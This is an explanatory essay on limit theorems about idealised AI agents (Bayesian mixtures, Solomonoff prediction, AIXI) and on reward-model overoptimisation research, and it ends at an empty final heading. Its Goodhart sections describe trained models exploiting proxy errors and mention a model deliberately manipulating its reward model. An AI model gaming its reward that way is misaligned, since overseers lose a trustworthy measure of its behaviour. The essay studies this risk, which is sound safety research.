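# Limit theorems about idealised AI agents and what they leave out

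## What a limit result says

A limit result is a theorem about what holds when some resource, such as time, data, computing power or optimisation, is perfect or grows without bound. Much of the theory of AI safety, the field that studies how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, consists of such theorems about idealised agents, which are mathematically defined agents with abilities that no physical system has. Deployed language models and software agents are trained systems, produced by a finite amount of training on finite hardware. How far a theorem about an idealised agent applies to them, if at all, depends on details that are easy to lose when one repeats only its conclusion.

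### Agents, environments and value

Most of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards by trial and error. *AIXIJS* (Aslanides, 2016), a master's thesis with software for running small versions of idealised agents, uses a maze of ten by ten tiles. The agent starts in the top left corner. One tile has a dispenser that gives a reward with probability 0.75 at each step the agent spends there, and the agent does not know which tile has the dispenser.

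The agent is whatever chooses the actions, which here are moves through the maze. The environment is everything that responds to those actions. After each action it returns an observation, such as a wall on the left, and a numerical reward. The history is the record of all actions, observations and rewards so far. A policy is a rule that gives the agent's action, or the probabilities of its actions, for each history. One example is to search row by row and stay put once a tile has given a reward.

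Because the dispenser pays by chance, nobody can know in advance what a policy will earn. Theorists therefore compare policies by expected value, the average of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. An endless future would usually add up to an infinite reward, so they also discount: a reward k steps ahead counts only βᵏ as much as an immediate one, for some β below 1. With β = 0.9, a payout ten steps away counts for about a third of a payout now. The value of a policy is then the expected sum of its discounted rewards,

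V = E[r₀ + βr₁ + β²r₂ + …],

and an agent that stands on the dispenser for good, with each payout worth 1, has a value of 0.75/(1 − 0.9) = 7.5. An optimal policy is one that no other policy beats in expected reward.

To find the dispenser in the maze, a Bayesian agent keeps a hypothesis for each tile and gives each hypothesis a weight. Its predictions are the weighted average of the hypotheses' predictions, called a Bayesian mixture. After every percept (an observation with its reward), the agent multiplies each weight by the probability that the hypothesis assigned to that percept, then divides by the probability that the whole mixture assigned to it. Suppose the maze has no walls and every tile starts with a weight of 1%. The agent steps onto a tile and gets nothing. The probability of getting nothing is 0.25 if the dispenser is on that tile and 1 if it is anywhere else. The weight of that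 tile therefore falls to about 0.25%, and the other weights rise slightly.

Aslanides makes one strong assumption here, called realisability, which is that the true environment is among the agent's hypotheses. If the dispenser moved from tile to tile, no hypothesis in the set would be true, but the agent would keep updating its weights.

### The parts of a limit result

A limit result needs a family of systems indexed by a resource, a property that each system has to some degree, and a claim about what happens to that property as the resource grows. In the maze, the family could be one agent after 1, 2, 3 and more steps. The property could be the gap between the value of the best policy from the agent's current position and the value of the policy it follows. If the gap shrinks to zero with probability 1 in every environment in a given class, the agent is asymptotically optimal in that class,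 meaning that its performance approaches the best still possible from wherever it has ended up.

Some theorems are about a perfect system, such as an optimal policy, rather than a family of growing finite systems. The properties of this limit system may differ from the limit properties, which are the values that the finite systems' properties approach as the systems grow.

A claim that holds "with probability 1" can still have exceptions, as long as their total probability is zero. The dispenser has about a one in a million chance of failing ten times in a row. Failing on every visit forever has probability zero, but it is still possible under the rules. These probabilities are also calculated under the model's assumptions. If the dispenser is broken and the model doesn't include broken dispensers, the dispenser will fail on every visit even though the theorem is correct.

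What a limit result says also depends on the order of "every" and "there is". *Convergence to the Truth* (Lin 2024) illustrates this with an observer who checks ravens one at a time to find out whether all of them are black. What Lin calls uniform convergence requires that there is a number n such that, in every possible world, the answer is right once n ravens have been checked. No method achieves this, because the observer could see n black ravens whether all ravens are black or the next one is white, and the same answer can't be right in both cases. Pointwise convergence reverses the order and requires only that in every possible world there is some n from which the answer is right. The observer can achieve this by answering "all black" until a counterexample turns up. But n then depends on which world the observer is in, which is what the observer is trying to find out.

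The observer can therefore be sure of reaching the truth but can never tell when this has happened. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Learning Theory* (2002) quotes William James's phrase for this, "No bell tolls". Asymptotic optimality has the same form. Aslanides defines it in the limit because the time an agent needs to learn depends on the environment, so one could not fairly judge the agent at any fixed time.

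When there are many questions instead of one, the order of the quantifiers can matter again. Kelly and Glymour (2022), in *Convergence to the Truth and Nothing but the Truth*, distinguish a theorist who arrives at the complete truth all at once from one who eventually gets each sentence right, but possibly at different times. The second theorist may still have errors at every date, though no single error lasts for ever.

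The philosopher Rudolf Carnap objected in 1945 that norms for the long run are no help, since people care about the short run. He had a point, since pointwise convergence permits an observer to see five black ravens, conclude that not all ravens are black, and correct the answer later. Lin replies by adding a condition, stability, which requires that a method never give up the truth once it has it. Suppose an observer answers "not all black" after five black ravens. If every raven is black, convergence forces a change of answer at some point, say after fifty. But if the first fifty ravens are black and the next one is white, the observer had the truth after five ravens and gave it up after fifty, which violates stability. So a method with both properties can never infer "not all black" from black ravens alone, even at the start. The long run constrains the short run here only because stability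 links them, and a convergence theorem alone includes no such condition.

### A coin, with and without a date

John Edmund Kerrich made a coin out of a wooden disc with lead on one side and tossed it 1,000 times. It landed heads 679 times. How close is 0.679 to the coin's true probability of heads, p?

By the law of large numbers, the average of a sample converges to the average of the population as data accumulate. *The Puzzle of Asymptotic Argument* (Clifton 2019) describes the conditions for this as mild. For the coin, the share of heads converges to p. However small a margin of error we choose, the estimate stays within it after some number of tosses, but the law does not specify that number.

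Hoeffding's inequality, which Wassily Hoeffding proved in 1963, does. If p̂ is the share of heads in n independent tosses, then

P(|p̂ − p| ≥ ε) ≤ 2·exp(−2nε²).

To keep the probability of an error of ε or more down to δ, make the right-hand side no larger than δ and solve for n:

n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

For an error of 0.05 with 99% confidence, δ is 0.01, ln(200) is about 5.3, and n is about 1,060 tosses. Kerrich's 1,000 tosses give an error of about 0.051 at the same confidence, which is still small enough to rule out a fair coin. Reducing the error to 0.01 would take about 26,500 tosses, while raising the confidence to 99.9% with the error still at 0.05 would take only about 1,520. The same n works for a coin of any bias, as long as the tosses are independent and the bias doesn't change.

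A finite-time bound is a theorem that limits how large the error can be after a stated amount of time or data. A limit result alone gives no such guarantee. *Asymptotics of Maximum Likelihood without the LLN or CLT* (Geyer, 2012) illustrates this with an estimator of a probability that equals 42 until the sample size n reaches ten billion and equals the usual estimate from then on. Both estimators have the same limit, so the limit gives no reason to prefer either, even though a probability cannot be 42. The paper quotes the statistician Lucien Le Cam, who described limit theorems as "logically devoid of content about what happens at any particular n".

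Neither Le Cam nor Geyer concludes that limits are useless. Le Cam admitted that the finite bounds he could prove were often too crude for practical use, and Geyer points out that limiting approximations often work well anyway. He calls them a heuristic and checks them by simulation. In one of his genetics examples, the approximation needed a correction for bias with 500 individuals but not with 2,000. Clifton proposes treating a limit like any other scientific model, which one hopes keeps the important features of finite samples and drops the rest. That seems right, but it only works if someone can check the model. Statisticians can do so by simulating a sample of 500, but nobody can simulate an agent that needs infinite computing power or run a system that does not exist yet.

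### What the theorems idealise

Unlimited time does not guarantee unlimited useful data. An agent that runs for longer usually sees more, but it can stay in one corner of the maze for ever and learn nothing about the rest of it.

Computing power matters even when there is nothing left to learn. To plan by brute force in a known environment, an agent has to consider every possible sequence of actions and responses. With four actions and two possible responses to each, there are about 10¹⁸ sequences of twenty steps. AIXI, an idealised agent that considers every computable environment, is even harder to implement, because no computer of any size can exactly calculate the weights it gives to those environments.

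Logical knowledge is a less obvious idealisation. A textbook Bayesian agent immediately knows everything its hypotheses imply, including consequences that would take a mathematician years to prove. A theorem also assumes perfect optimisation when it takes the agent's policy to be the best one, whereas real training stops at whatever policy it has found.

| What is unlimited or perfect | What the theorem grants | A safety result that uses it |
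|---|---|---|
| Time | The agent acts for ever | Asymptotic optimality of agents that keep exploring |
| Data | Observations never run out | A Bayesian agent comes to predict the true value of its own policy |
| Computing power | Every calculation is free | AIXI's choice of the best action under its own mixture |
| Logical knowledge | The agent can work through proofs without end | Logical induction: beliefs about mathematics that become consistent in the limit |
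| Optimisation | Both players play as well as possible | Debate: a judge with limited computing power can settle very hard questions |

Many theorems idealise several of these at once. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) note in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* that the debate result in the last row also assumes debaters with unlimited computing power. They add that it remains unclear whether debate works without it.

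### Why safety theorists use them

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) contrasts safety research with most AI research, which tries to show what a system can do and can settle that with a successful demonstration. Safety research has to show that dangerous behaviour is absent, even under conditions that no evaluation included. No number of clean tests can prove a universal claim such as "this system never sabotages its operators' work", though a single failure would refute it.

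For weak systems, a developer can get around this by arguing that they could not cause severe harm even if they tried. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) considered that argument appropriate for the models of its time, but warned that it "may stop applying soon". Once it does, a developer needs some other reason to believe that a system capable of great harm will not cause it. Human feedback may not provide one, because people may be unable to judge a system's behaviour efficiently when it matches or exceeds them across many tasks. Buhl and colleagues start from this problem.

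A theorem can cover AI systems stronger than today's before they exist and can be tested, if its assumptions hold for them. This is much of the appeal of what the Alignment Team of the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, calls asymptotic guarantees. These are proofs that a training process will meet a stated specification if it has enough resources, such as good human data, training time and network capacity. The team thinks that evidence from current models may be too weak on its own and that full formal verification may be too hard. It wants to combine these proofs with evidence that training actually converges, but admits that it is far from being able to make a convincing case for any system's safety this way.

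A limit result depends heavily on its assumptions. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) considers a system that developers would train to approximate Bayesian predictions and never reward for the effects of those predictions on the world. It proves that training is unlikely to produce a predictor that would cause more than a set amount of harm when used with safeguards. The proof assumes that training proceeds in a certain way and that dangerous predictors are rare among those that training could produce. One can check the proof without building the predictor, but whether dangerous predictors are that rare is a question about trained systems, which the proof does not settle. The result also does not prevent anyone from making the predictor part of a system that acts on its own.

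## When a limit describes finite systems

A theorem about an unlimited agent can be correct and still describe a large but finite system poorly. Philosophers of physics have long argued over the same problem, because physicists often treat a kettle of water as though it held infinitely many molecules.

### Approximations and idealisations

Norton (2012), in *Approximation and Idealization*, distinguishes two things a limit can provide. An approximation is an inexact description of the target, the system one wants to know about. An idealisation is another system, real or imaginary, some of whose properties describe the target inexactly. Consider a small weight that falls from rest through thin air. At first, its speed after t seconds is very close to gt, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. As a statement about that weight, "speed = gt" is an approximation. An imagined second weight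 that falls in a vacuum, where the formula is exact, is an idealisation.

One can always turn an idealisation into an approximation by keeping the description and discarding the imaginary system, but the reverse is not always possible. For example, a colony of bacteria grows roughly as n(t) = n(0)·exp(kt). The formula is almost never exactly right, since bacteria come in whole numbers, but it gets more accurate as the colony grows. For an infinite colony, however, the formula becomes "infinity = infinity" and no longer describes any growth, so an infinite colony can't serve as the idealisation.

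Norton compares the surface area and volume of three solids to show what can happen in a limit. One is a capsule made of a cylinder of radius 1 and length a, with half a sphere on each end. Its area is 2πa + 4π and its volume is πa + 4π/3, so the ratio of area to volume tends to 2 as a grows. An infinitely long cylinder of radius 1 also has a ratio of 2, if its ratio is defined as the limit for longer and longer pieces cut from it. The limit property and the limit system agree, so the infinite cylinder is a good idealisation of a long capsule.

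A sphere of radius r has a surface-area-to-volume ratio of 3/r, which tends to 0 as r grows. But there is no infinite sphere with a ratio of 0, because a sphere consists of all the points at one distance from a centre, and no point in space is infinitely far from another. The number 0 is still a good approximation of the ratio for very large spheres, although it isn't a property of any limit system.

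Stretching a sphere of radius 1 in one direction produces an ellipsoid whose tips lie at a distance a from the centre. Its volume is 4πa/3 and its area approaches π²a as a grows, so the ratio of area to volume tends to 3π/4, or about 2.36. This time the limit system exists. It is the same infinite cylinder as before, with a ratio of 2. The ratios differ because the ellipsoid tapers. Halfway from the centre to either tip, its radius is about 0.87 however long it gets, while the cylinder's radius is 1 everywhere.

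| Solid | Ratio at size 1 | At size 10 | At size 100 | Limit of the ratios | Ratio of the limit system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capsule (size = a) | 2.57 | 2.12 | 2.01 | 2 | 2 |
| Sphere (size = r) | 3 | 0.3 | 0.03 | 0 | There is no limit system |
| Ellipsoid (size = a) | 3 | 2.37 | 2.36 | 3π/4 ≈ 2.36 | 2 |

Using the infinite cylinder to predict the ratio of a long ellipsoid gives an error of about 15%, and making the ellipsoid longer would not help. Norton describes a worse case from physics, a row of masses joined by springs. Every finite row conserves energy, and its present state fixes its future, but an infinite row can violate both principles by starting to move spontaneously. Physicists add conditions to exclude such motions, and Norton points out that they choose those conditions by looking at how finite systems behave.

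### The dispute over infinite systems

Some philosophers think certain infinite idealisations are indispensable. Their favourite example is the phase transition, such as the boiling of water. Physicists define a phase transition by a sudden break in quantities such as density, but in the standard theory these quantities always change smoothly in a system with finitely many particles. The physicist Leo Kadanoff concluded that "the existence of a phase transition requires an infinite system". *Infinite Idealizations in Science*, by Fletcher, Palacios and colleagues, traces the modern debate to a 2002 book by the philosopher Robert Batterman. According to Strevens's summary in *The Structure of Asymptotic Idealization*, Batterman holds that models resting on non-existent infinities are essential for explaining some behaviour, and that they bring out large-scale features that mostly determine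 what happens, whatever the smaller details are.

Norton replies that the break doesn't require an infinite system. His toy example is a family of potential wells, fₙ(x) = (x/L)²ⁿ, all of them smooth curves. With n = 1, the curve's height is 0.81 at x = 0.9L and 1.21 at x = 1.1L. With n = 100, the heights are about 0.0000000007 and 190 million. The limit of these curves has a sheer wall at L, and for large n no measurement could distinguish the curve from the wall, even though every system in the family is finite. Norton credits the philosopher Jeremy Butterfield with a slogan for this, "emergence before the limit". Butterfield also holds that behaviour can be both new at the large scale and derivable from the parts, so accepting emergence doesn't require giving up reduction. Norton adds that a perfectly sharp break in boiling water would refute the theory that water consists of finitely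 many molecules.

Strevens agrees with much of this but thinks Norton goes too far. His example is genetic drift, the random part of the change in a population's genes from one generation to the next. Suppose each newborn has a 60% chance of carrying a certain trait. In a population of 10, the share of carriers will typically differ from 60% by about 15 percentage points. In a population of 1,000, it will typically differ by about 1.5. Biologists who want to leave drift out of a model cannot set it to zero directly, because it has no parameter of its own, so they assume an infinite population. They cannot simply put infinity into the original model either, but Strevens argues that a proper infinite model can be built from the finite one, and that biologists use it to explain things. For instance, the sickle-cell gene persists where malaria is common because one copy protects against the disease,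 although two copies cause severe anaemia. Drift plays no part in that explanation, and biologists make this clear by using a model without it.

Batterman and Strevens are mainly concerned with explanation. A developer who asks whether a particular model will sabotage its operators' work needs a prediction about a finite system. An approximation is enough for that, as long as someone has shown that it holds for systems of that size.

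On a strict view, an idealisation is justified only if one can put back everything it left out and recover a complete description of the target. Nobody has a complete description of a trained language model, so on this view no theorem about idealised agents could be justified as a guide to one. Luo and Chua (2026), in *De-Idealizing De-Idealization*, argue that this standard is too high even for physics. Niels Bohr's 1913 model of the hydrogen atom ignored relativity's effects on the electron. Arnold Sommerfeld later added them, and his model refined Bohr's energy levels and reduced to Bohr's model for slow electrons. This showed that Bohr's results had not depended on the omission, even though both models still left out the proton's internal structure.

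Luo and Chua name three ways to check an idealisation without fully reversing it: relaxing an assumption within the model, comparing the model with other models, and comparing it with measurements. Bohr's model passed a check of the third kind when its prediction of the Rydberg constant, which sets the wavelengths of hydrogen's light, came close to the measured value. Luo and Chua also think that Norton, Butterfield and others have largely answered the worry that infinite idealisations are indispensable. These partial checks suit AI theory well. A theorem that assumes unlimited data and unlimited computing power gains some support when a version that limits only the data reaches nearly the same conclusion, but that support covers only the assumption about data.

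### Five things a limit can lose

Five kinds of information can disappear when one passes from finite systems to a limit.

1. Rates and constants. The capsule's ratio comes within 1% of 2 only when its cylinder is about 65 times as long as its radius, and nothing in the limit reveals the number 65. A finite-time bound would supply it.
2. What happens on the way. A quantity can rise before it falls, and its limit records only where it ends up.
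3. Graded quantities turned into all-or-nothing ones. A small probability becomes zero, a strong tendency becomes a certainty, and a steep curve becomes a wall.
4. Internal structure and training history. Many theorems describe an agent only by its policy, so they treat two systems with the same policy as one, whatever computations they run and however they came to run them.
5. Assumptions that stay false at every finite size. Some assumptions become more nearly true as a system grows. Others do not, and then the limit may belong to a different sequence of systems from the one that developers are building.

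Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, give a clear account of how internal structure and training history drop out. With unlimited model capacity, perfect data and unlimited computing power, they argue, training would find a model that fully satisfies its objective, so the objective alone would determine behaviour. Real training falls short of that by the sum of three errors:

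total shortfall = optimisation error + estimation error + approximation error.

Optimisation error arises because training stops before it has found the best available model. Estimation error arises because the training data are a limited sample of the world, and approximation error arises because no network of finite size can represent every function. These errors affect what a model learns as well as how well it scores. A vision model trained mostly on images of insects on leaves may learn to use leaves as a cue, and then fail when an insect sits on something else. A theorem about the perfect model does not cover such shortcuts, because the perfect model would not rely on them.

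Maier and colleagues also discuss standard learning theory's assumption that the world supplying the data stays the same whatever the model does. A recommendation system changes what its users watch and click on, and those clicks become its next data. Making the system more powerful makes the assumption less accurate, because a more powerful system changes its users more.

### When zero means rare

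The following illustration shows how much a graded quantity can matter. A policy gives a score to each of two actions and chooses between them by softmax, a common rule for turning scores into probabilities. If the better action's score is higher by Δ, then

P(worse action) = 1 / (1 + exp(Δ/T)).

The temperature T controls how random the choice is. As T goes to 0, Δ/T grows without bound and the probability of the worse action goes to 0, so the limiting policy never takes it.

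If the scaled gap Δ/T is 10, the probability is about 0.000045, or about 45 in a million decisions. If the scaled gap is 5, it is about 6,700 in a million, and if it is 20, about one in 500 million.

Whether 45 in a million can be rounded down to zero depends on what the worse action does. If it loses one point of reward, the policy loses 0.000045 points per decision on average, and "never" is a good approximation. If it deletes a hospital's records, even one occurrence is too many. The policy has a 36% chance of taking the worse action at least once over ten thousand independent decisions, and is practically certain to over a million. The result also depends on which limit is taken first. With endless decisions at any fixed temperature above zero, the policy will eventually take the worse action with probability 1, but if the temperature is set to zero first, it never will.

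If the gap Δ is small relative to T, the policy often takes the worse action even when T is small. For example, when Δ is 0.001 and T is 0.01, it takes the worse action about 47.5% of the time. If the two actions have the same score, the policy takes each with probability one half at every temperature, and therefore also in the limit. But always taking the first action is also optimal, and so is always taking the second. A theorem about one of those optimal policies may not describe the softmax policy, for the same reason that the infinite cylinder did not describe the ellipsoid.

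### Optimising a proxy

A limit can also leave out what happens on the way to it. The best-measured example in AI safety concerns Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Developers often train a reward model to predict which of two responses people would prefer, and then train a language model to produce responses that score well. The reward model is a proxy for what people want and always has some errors. Training hard enough for a high score tends to produce responses that score well because of those errors.

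To find out how much optimisation of a proxy is too much, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, needed to know the true quality of a great many responses. Human judgements would have cost too much, so they used the scores of a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead and called these the gold reward. They then trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on that model's preferences. One way they optimised a proxy was best-of-n sampling, which means generating n responses and keeping the one with the highest proxy score. They measured the amount of optimisation by the KL divergence, a measure of how far the resulting distribution of responses has moved from the original one. For best-of-n, it is log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 0 for a single response and about 5.9 for a thousand.

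If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the gold reward closely followed

R = d(α − βd),

where α and β depend on the proxy. The gain from optimisation is αd, and the loss from exploiting the proxy's errors is βd², which is small at first but grows faster. Setting the slope α − 2βd to zero puts the peak at d = α/(2β). With α = 1 and β = 0.1, as an illustration, R rises to 2.5 at d = 5, is back at 0 at d = 10 and keeps falling after that.

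R goes to minus infinity as d grows, and Gao and colleagues note that the β term implies an unbounded loss of utility. Yet every amount of optimisation up to d = 10 leaves the responses better than the original model's, and d = 5 is the best place to stop. The limit doesn't determine either number, and someone who knew only the limit would wrongly conclude that one should not optimise the proxy at all.

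Gao and colleagues chose the formula from data with n up to 1,000, then tested it successfully with n up to 60,000, where d is about 3.2. With the illustrative coefficients, the peak at d = 5 would need about 200 billion samples per prompt, far outside that range, although they did see measured gold rewards rise and then fall within the ranges they tested. The formula must eventually fail because there are finitely many texts of limited length, so the gold reward model gives some text the lowest score, and the average cannot fall below that. Gao and colleagues also caution that a model capable of deliberately manipulating its reward model might break the pattern much earlier.

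For reinforcement learning, where training changes the model itself, they found a different curve, R = d(α − β log d). *Direct alignment* methods train on preferences without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the same curve fits these methods too, with GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold reward. A quadratic in d, like the best-of-n curve, fitted about equally well. The rise and fall seems better established than any formula for it, which is another reason not to trust the formulas as d goes to infinity.

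### What the tails decide

Developers usually try to prevent overoptimisation by penalising the trained model's KL divergence from the original model, which keeps the two close. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) asked whether this can work in the limit. They write the proxy reward as U = V + X, where V is the true utility of a response and X is the proxy's error. The answer depends on how likely extremely large errors are. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of values above t shrinks more slowly than any exponential as t grows, and light-tailed otherwise.

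If the proxy reward is heavy-tailed, a policy can have an arbitrarily high expected proxy reward while its KL divergence from the original policy is arbitrarily small. The proof shifts a probability of c/t onto responses with rewards above t. This adds at least about c to the average reward, and for large t the KL divergence is roughly (c/t)·(log(c/(tq)) − 1), where q is the original probability of such rewards. Suppose c = 10 and the tail is heavy, with q = 1/t³. For t = 1,000, the policy picks an extreme response 1% of the time, and the KL divergence is about 0.15. For t = 1,000,000, the divergence is only about 0.0003, and the reward is just as large. With a light tail such as q = exp(−t), the divergence stays close to 10 in both cases, because extreme responses are so rare under the original policy that making them even slightly common requires a large divergence.

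When the error is heavy-tailed and the utility is light-tailed, such a policy scores extremely well but is no more useful than the original model. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart. But the theorem shows only that such policies exist. They say that the outcome of training depends on its dynamics, and the limit leaves out training history.

Their other main result is much more hopeful. If error and utility are independent and both light-tailed, and utility has no upper bound, then expected utility grows without bound as the penalty weakens towards zero. For example, suppose utility V and error X are independent standard normal variables. The best policy under a penalty of weight w multiplies the original probability of each response by a factor proportional to exp(U/w), which is exp(V/w) times exp(X/w). This favours utility and error equally, so the mean of each rises by 1/w.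 The KL divergence is 1/w², so expected utility equals its square root, d. This is Gao and colleagues' curve with α = 1 and β = 0, which is a rising straight line.

Kwa and colleagues tested two real reward models to see which of the two theorems applies. For the larger model, they scored 30,000 random token sequences and 16,000 responses from a chat model. The rewards on the chat model's responses looked roughly normal and therefore light-tailed. They also searched for sequences with unusually high scores. A policy that used the best of these 1% of the time would have gained less than 0.03 in reward, with a KL divergence of more than 13. The search covered a tiny fraction of the possible sequences, so it could have missed rare extremes. Strictly speaking, no reward model with a finite context window can be heavy-tailed, because it has finitely many possible inputs and therefore a maximum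 score. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge this and treat a distribution as heavy-tailed in practice if a heavy-tailed one fits it well over the range it covers.

The evidence on tails favours the hopeful theorem, but Gao and colleagues measured a decline that it rules out. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that error and utility are not independent. In their example, utility is normal with variance 1. The proxy's error is normal with variance 4 for responses with utility between −1 and 1, and zero for all others. The error averages zero at every level of utility, but a proxy score above 6 is more than a million times as likely to come from a middling response with a large error as from an excellent one. However high the required score, almost all the selected responses will be middling.

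More training data will not necessarily make the errors independent. A reward model that has learned to give long answers high scores will still do so when they are too long, so it makes its largest errors on the most optimised responses. The independence assumption may well be false at every finite size, in which case the straight line is the limit only for systems with independent errors, which nobody builds.

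### Can anyone find the peak in advance?

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, also found that the tail of the error is decisive. They call Goodhart's law weak when further optimisation of the measure does nothing for the true goal, and strong when it harms that goal. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) drops the assumption that goal and error are independent and adds a benign case, in which further optimisation remains useful. Maier and colleagues summarise these results as showing that the benign case occurs when the goal has a heavier tail than the error.

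Maier and colleagues argue from this that nobody can say in advance when optimisation will start to do harm, because nobody can write down what people want as a formula and so nobody can know the tail of a proxy's error. They think the strong form is a plausible default for general-purpose AI and call for a limit on how far developers optimise it. The tail is indeed uncertain, because it concerns events too rare to show up in ordinary tests. But not knowing the tail is no evidence that it is heavy, and Maier and colleagues acknowledge that the theorems cover only particular families of distributions. Their case for a safety margin is stronger than their case that the harmful regime is the default.

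Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, approach the same question through the amount of data. In their model, each possible response has a normally distributed true reward with standard deviation σ, and a given prompt makes a fraction p of the responses suitable. The proxy learns from M comparisons between pairs of responses, which involve at most 2M different responses, of which about 2pM suit the prompt. Data can't help anyone choose among responses that never appeared in a comparison, and the best of m normal draws is on average at most σ√(2 log m) above the mean. A KL budget of K imposes a separate cap of σ√(2K). The gain over the original model is therefore at most

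σ√(2·min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

Unlike the limit theorems, this result holds for every finite M and K, constants included, and for any method of fitting the proxy. For example, with σ = 1, p = 0.01 and 300,000 comparisons, the data cap the gain at about 4.2, and a KL budget above 8.7 cannot raise that cap. Ten times as much data would raise it only to about 4.7. Aouad and colleagues therefore recommend letting the budget grow with the logarithm of the amount of data.

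The test of the dependence on data used a gold reward model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. It measured the highest gold reward that best-of-n reached with each proxy on 128 new prompts, with 8,192 responses each. For the smallest proxies and noiseless labels, a fit with √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. These results clearly rule out growth as fast as √M or M. The choice between √(log M) and log M is less certain, because a fit with log M explained 99.0% and did slightly better than √(log M) when the labels for the smallest proxies were noisy.

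The bound caps the gain but does not predict a decline. To prove that a proxy can come close to the cap, Aouad and colleagues use an ideal proxy that scores each response by its average true reward given the data. Optimising this proxy harder may stop helping, but on average it cannot lower the true reward. The decline that Gao and colleagues measured must then come from the shortcomings of trained proxies, which the bound leaves out. Aouad and colleagues also used a reward model instead of people, and chose or reweighted sampled responses instead of training a policy. They leave tests of their scaling law with human preferences and trained policies to future work.

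## Universal prediction and AIXI

The agent in the maze satisfied realisability because it had a hypothesis for every tile that could hold the dispenser. In 1964, Ray Solomonoff proposed a much larger set of every hypothesis that a computer program can express. AIXI, which Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, plans its actions using a set of this kind.

### Solomonoff's distribution

Suppose the task is to predict a sequence of 0s and 1s, one bit at a time. Let U be a universal machine, which is a computer that can run any program, including programs that imitate other computers. The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of a sequence x is the length in bits of the shortest program that makes U print x. A million alternating 0s and 1s have low complexity because a short loop prints them. A million coin tosses almost certainly have a complexity of about a million, because no program much shorter than the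 list of results can reproduce it.

Solomonoff's distribution gives x the probability

M(x) = Σₚ 2^(−ℓ(p)),

where the sum covers every program p that makes U print something beginning with x, and ℓ(p) is the length of p in bits. Someone who wrote a program by tossing a coin for each bit would write p with probability 2^(−ℓ(p)). M(x) is therefore the probability that a random program's output begins with x. The predicted probability that the next bit is b is M(xb)/M(x), where xb is x followed by b.

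For example, suppose only two programs produce output beginning with 010101. One is 20 bits long and alternates forever, while the other is 30 bits long and prints only 1s after the sixth bit. The shorter program has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times the weight of the longer one, so the probability that the next bit is 0 is about 99.9%.

One can also write the distribution as a Bayesian mixture,

ξ(x) = Σ_ν 2^(−K(ν)) · ν(x).

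Here ν is an environment, ν(x) is the probability that it produces x, and K(ν) is the length of the shortest program for ν. An environment can involve chance, like a coin that lands heads 67.9% of the time. M and ξ are equivalent for most purposes, though not always equal.

### What the convergence theorem guarantees

Solomonoff published an error bound in 1978. Let μ be the true environment, which may be any computable one. Let ξₜ be the mixture's probability that bit t is 1, given the bits before it, and let μₜ be the true probability. For binary sequences,

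Σₜ E[(ξₜ − μₜ)²] ≤ (ln 2 / 2) · K(μ),

where E is the average over the histories that μ can produce. Rathmanner and Hutter's *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) counts the error on both possible values of each bit, which doubles the bound, and allows for an extra constant.

The proof uses the fact that the mixture ξ includes μ with weight 2^(−K(μ)), so ξ(x) is at least 2^(−K(μ)) times μ(x) for every x. The natural logarithm of μ(x)/ξ(x) is therefore at most K(μ)·ln 2, however long x is. The average of this logarithm under μ is the total KL divergence of the predictions from the truth. At each step the divergence is at least twice the squared error, so the expected total squared error is at most half of K(μ)·ln 2.

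If the shortest program for the environment has a million bits, or 125 kilobytes, the bound on the sum is about 347,000. The sum stays finite even if the sequence never ends, so the errors must eventually become small. In a deterministic environment, every wrong guess adds at least 0.25 to the sum, so there can be at most about 1.39 million wrong guesses. *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors* (2007) also puts the number of errors on the order of K.

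This is more informative than a bare limit, but it doesn't determine when the errors occur. A squared error can't exceed 1, so the bound doesn't limit the errors in the first 347,000 steps. Always predicting 50% gives a squared error of 0.25 per step in a deterministic environment, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that the mixture has a lower total error until about step 1.39 million. Hutter's *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction* (1999) accordingly describes the result as a justification for using the method on long sequences of low complexity.

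The errors can also come very late. An environment that prints 0 for 10¹⁰⁰ steps and then changes its behaviour needs only a slightly longer program than one that changes at once, because 10¹⁰⁰ has a short description. The theorem also does not weight errors by their consequences, so a wrong forecast about a car's brakes counts the same as one about the colour of a pixel.

### The choice of machine

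K depends on U, since a sequence with a short program on one machine may need a longer one on another. But any universal machine can simulate any other using a translation program of some fixed length c, so changing the machine changes K by at most c. A 10,000-bit translation program would raise the error bound by at most about 3,500.

For a particular sequence, however, the choice of machine can make an arbitrarily large difference. Sterkenburg points out in *Solomonoff induction* (2026) that the ratio between the probabilities two machines assign to a sequence can take any value if one chooses the machines after seeing the sequence. He adds that for any two versions of Solomonoff's predictor, there are sequences on which their predictions never converge.

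No computer can calculate M exactly, and a 1963 argument by the philosopher Hilary Putnam shows that no computable substitute can keep the full guarantee. For any computable predictor, a program can run the predictor and always output a next bit to which it gives a probability of at most 50%. The resulting sequence is computable, but the predictor never becomes reliable on it. The limit system is therefore reliable in every computable environment, while none of its computable approximations is, however much computing power they use.

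Sterkenburg concludes that advising developers to approximate Solomonoff's predictor amounts to little more than telling them to include as many hypotheses as possible. This seems right about universality, but a predictor can be useful without being universal. Putnam's procedure has to run the predictor at every step, and many environments that people care about may contain nothing that does this. The theorem about M does not establish whether a predictor is reliable in those environments.

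### How close trained predictors come

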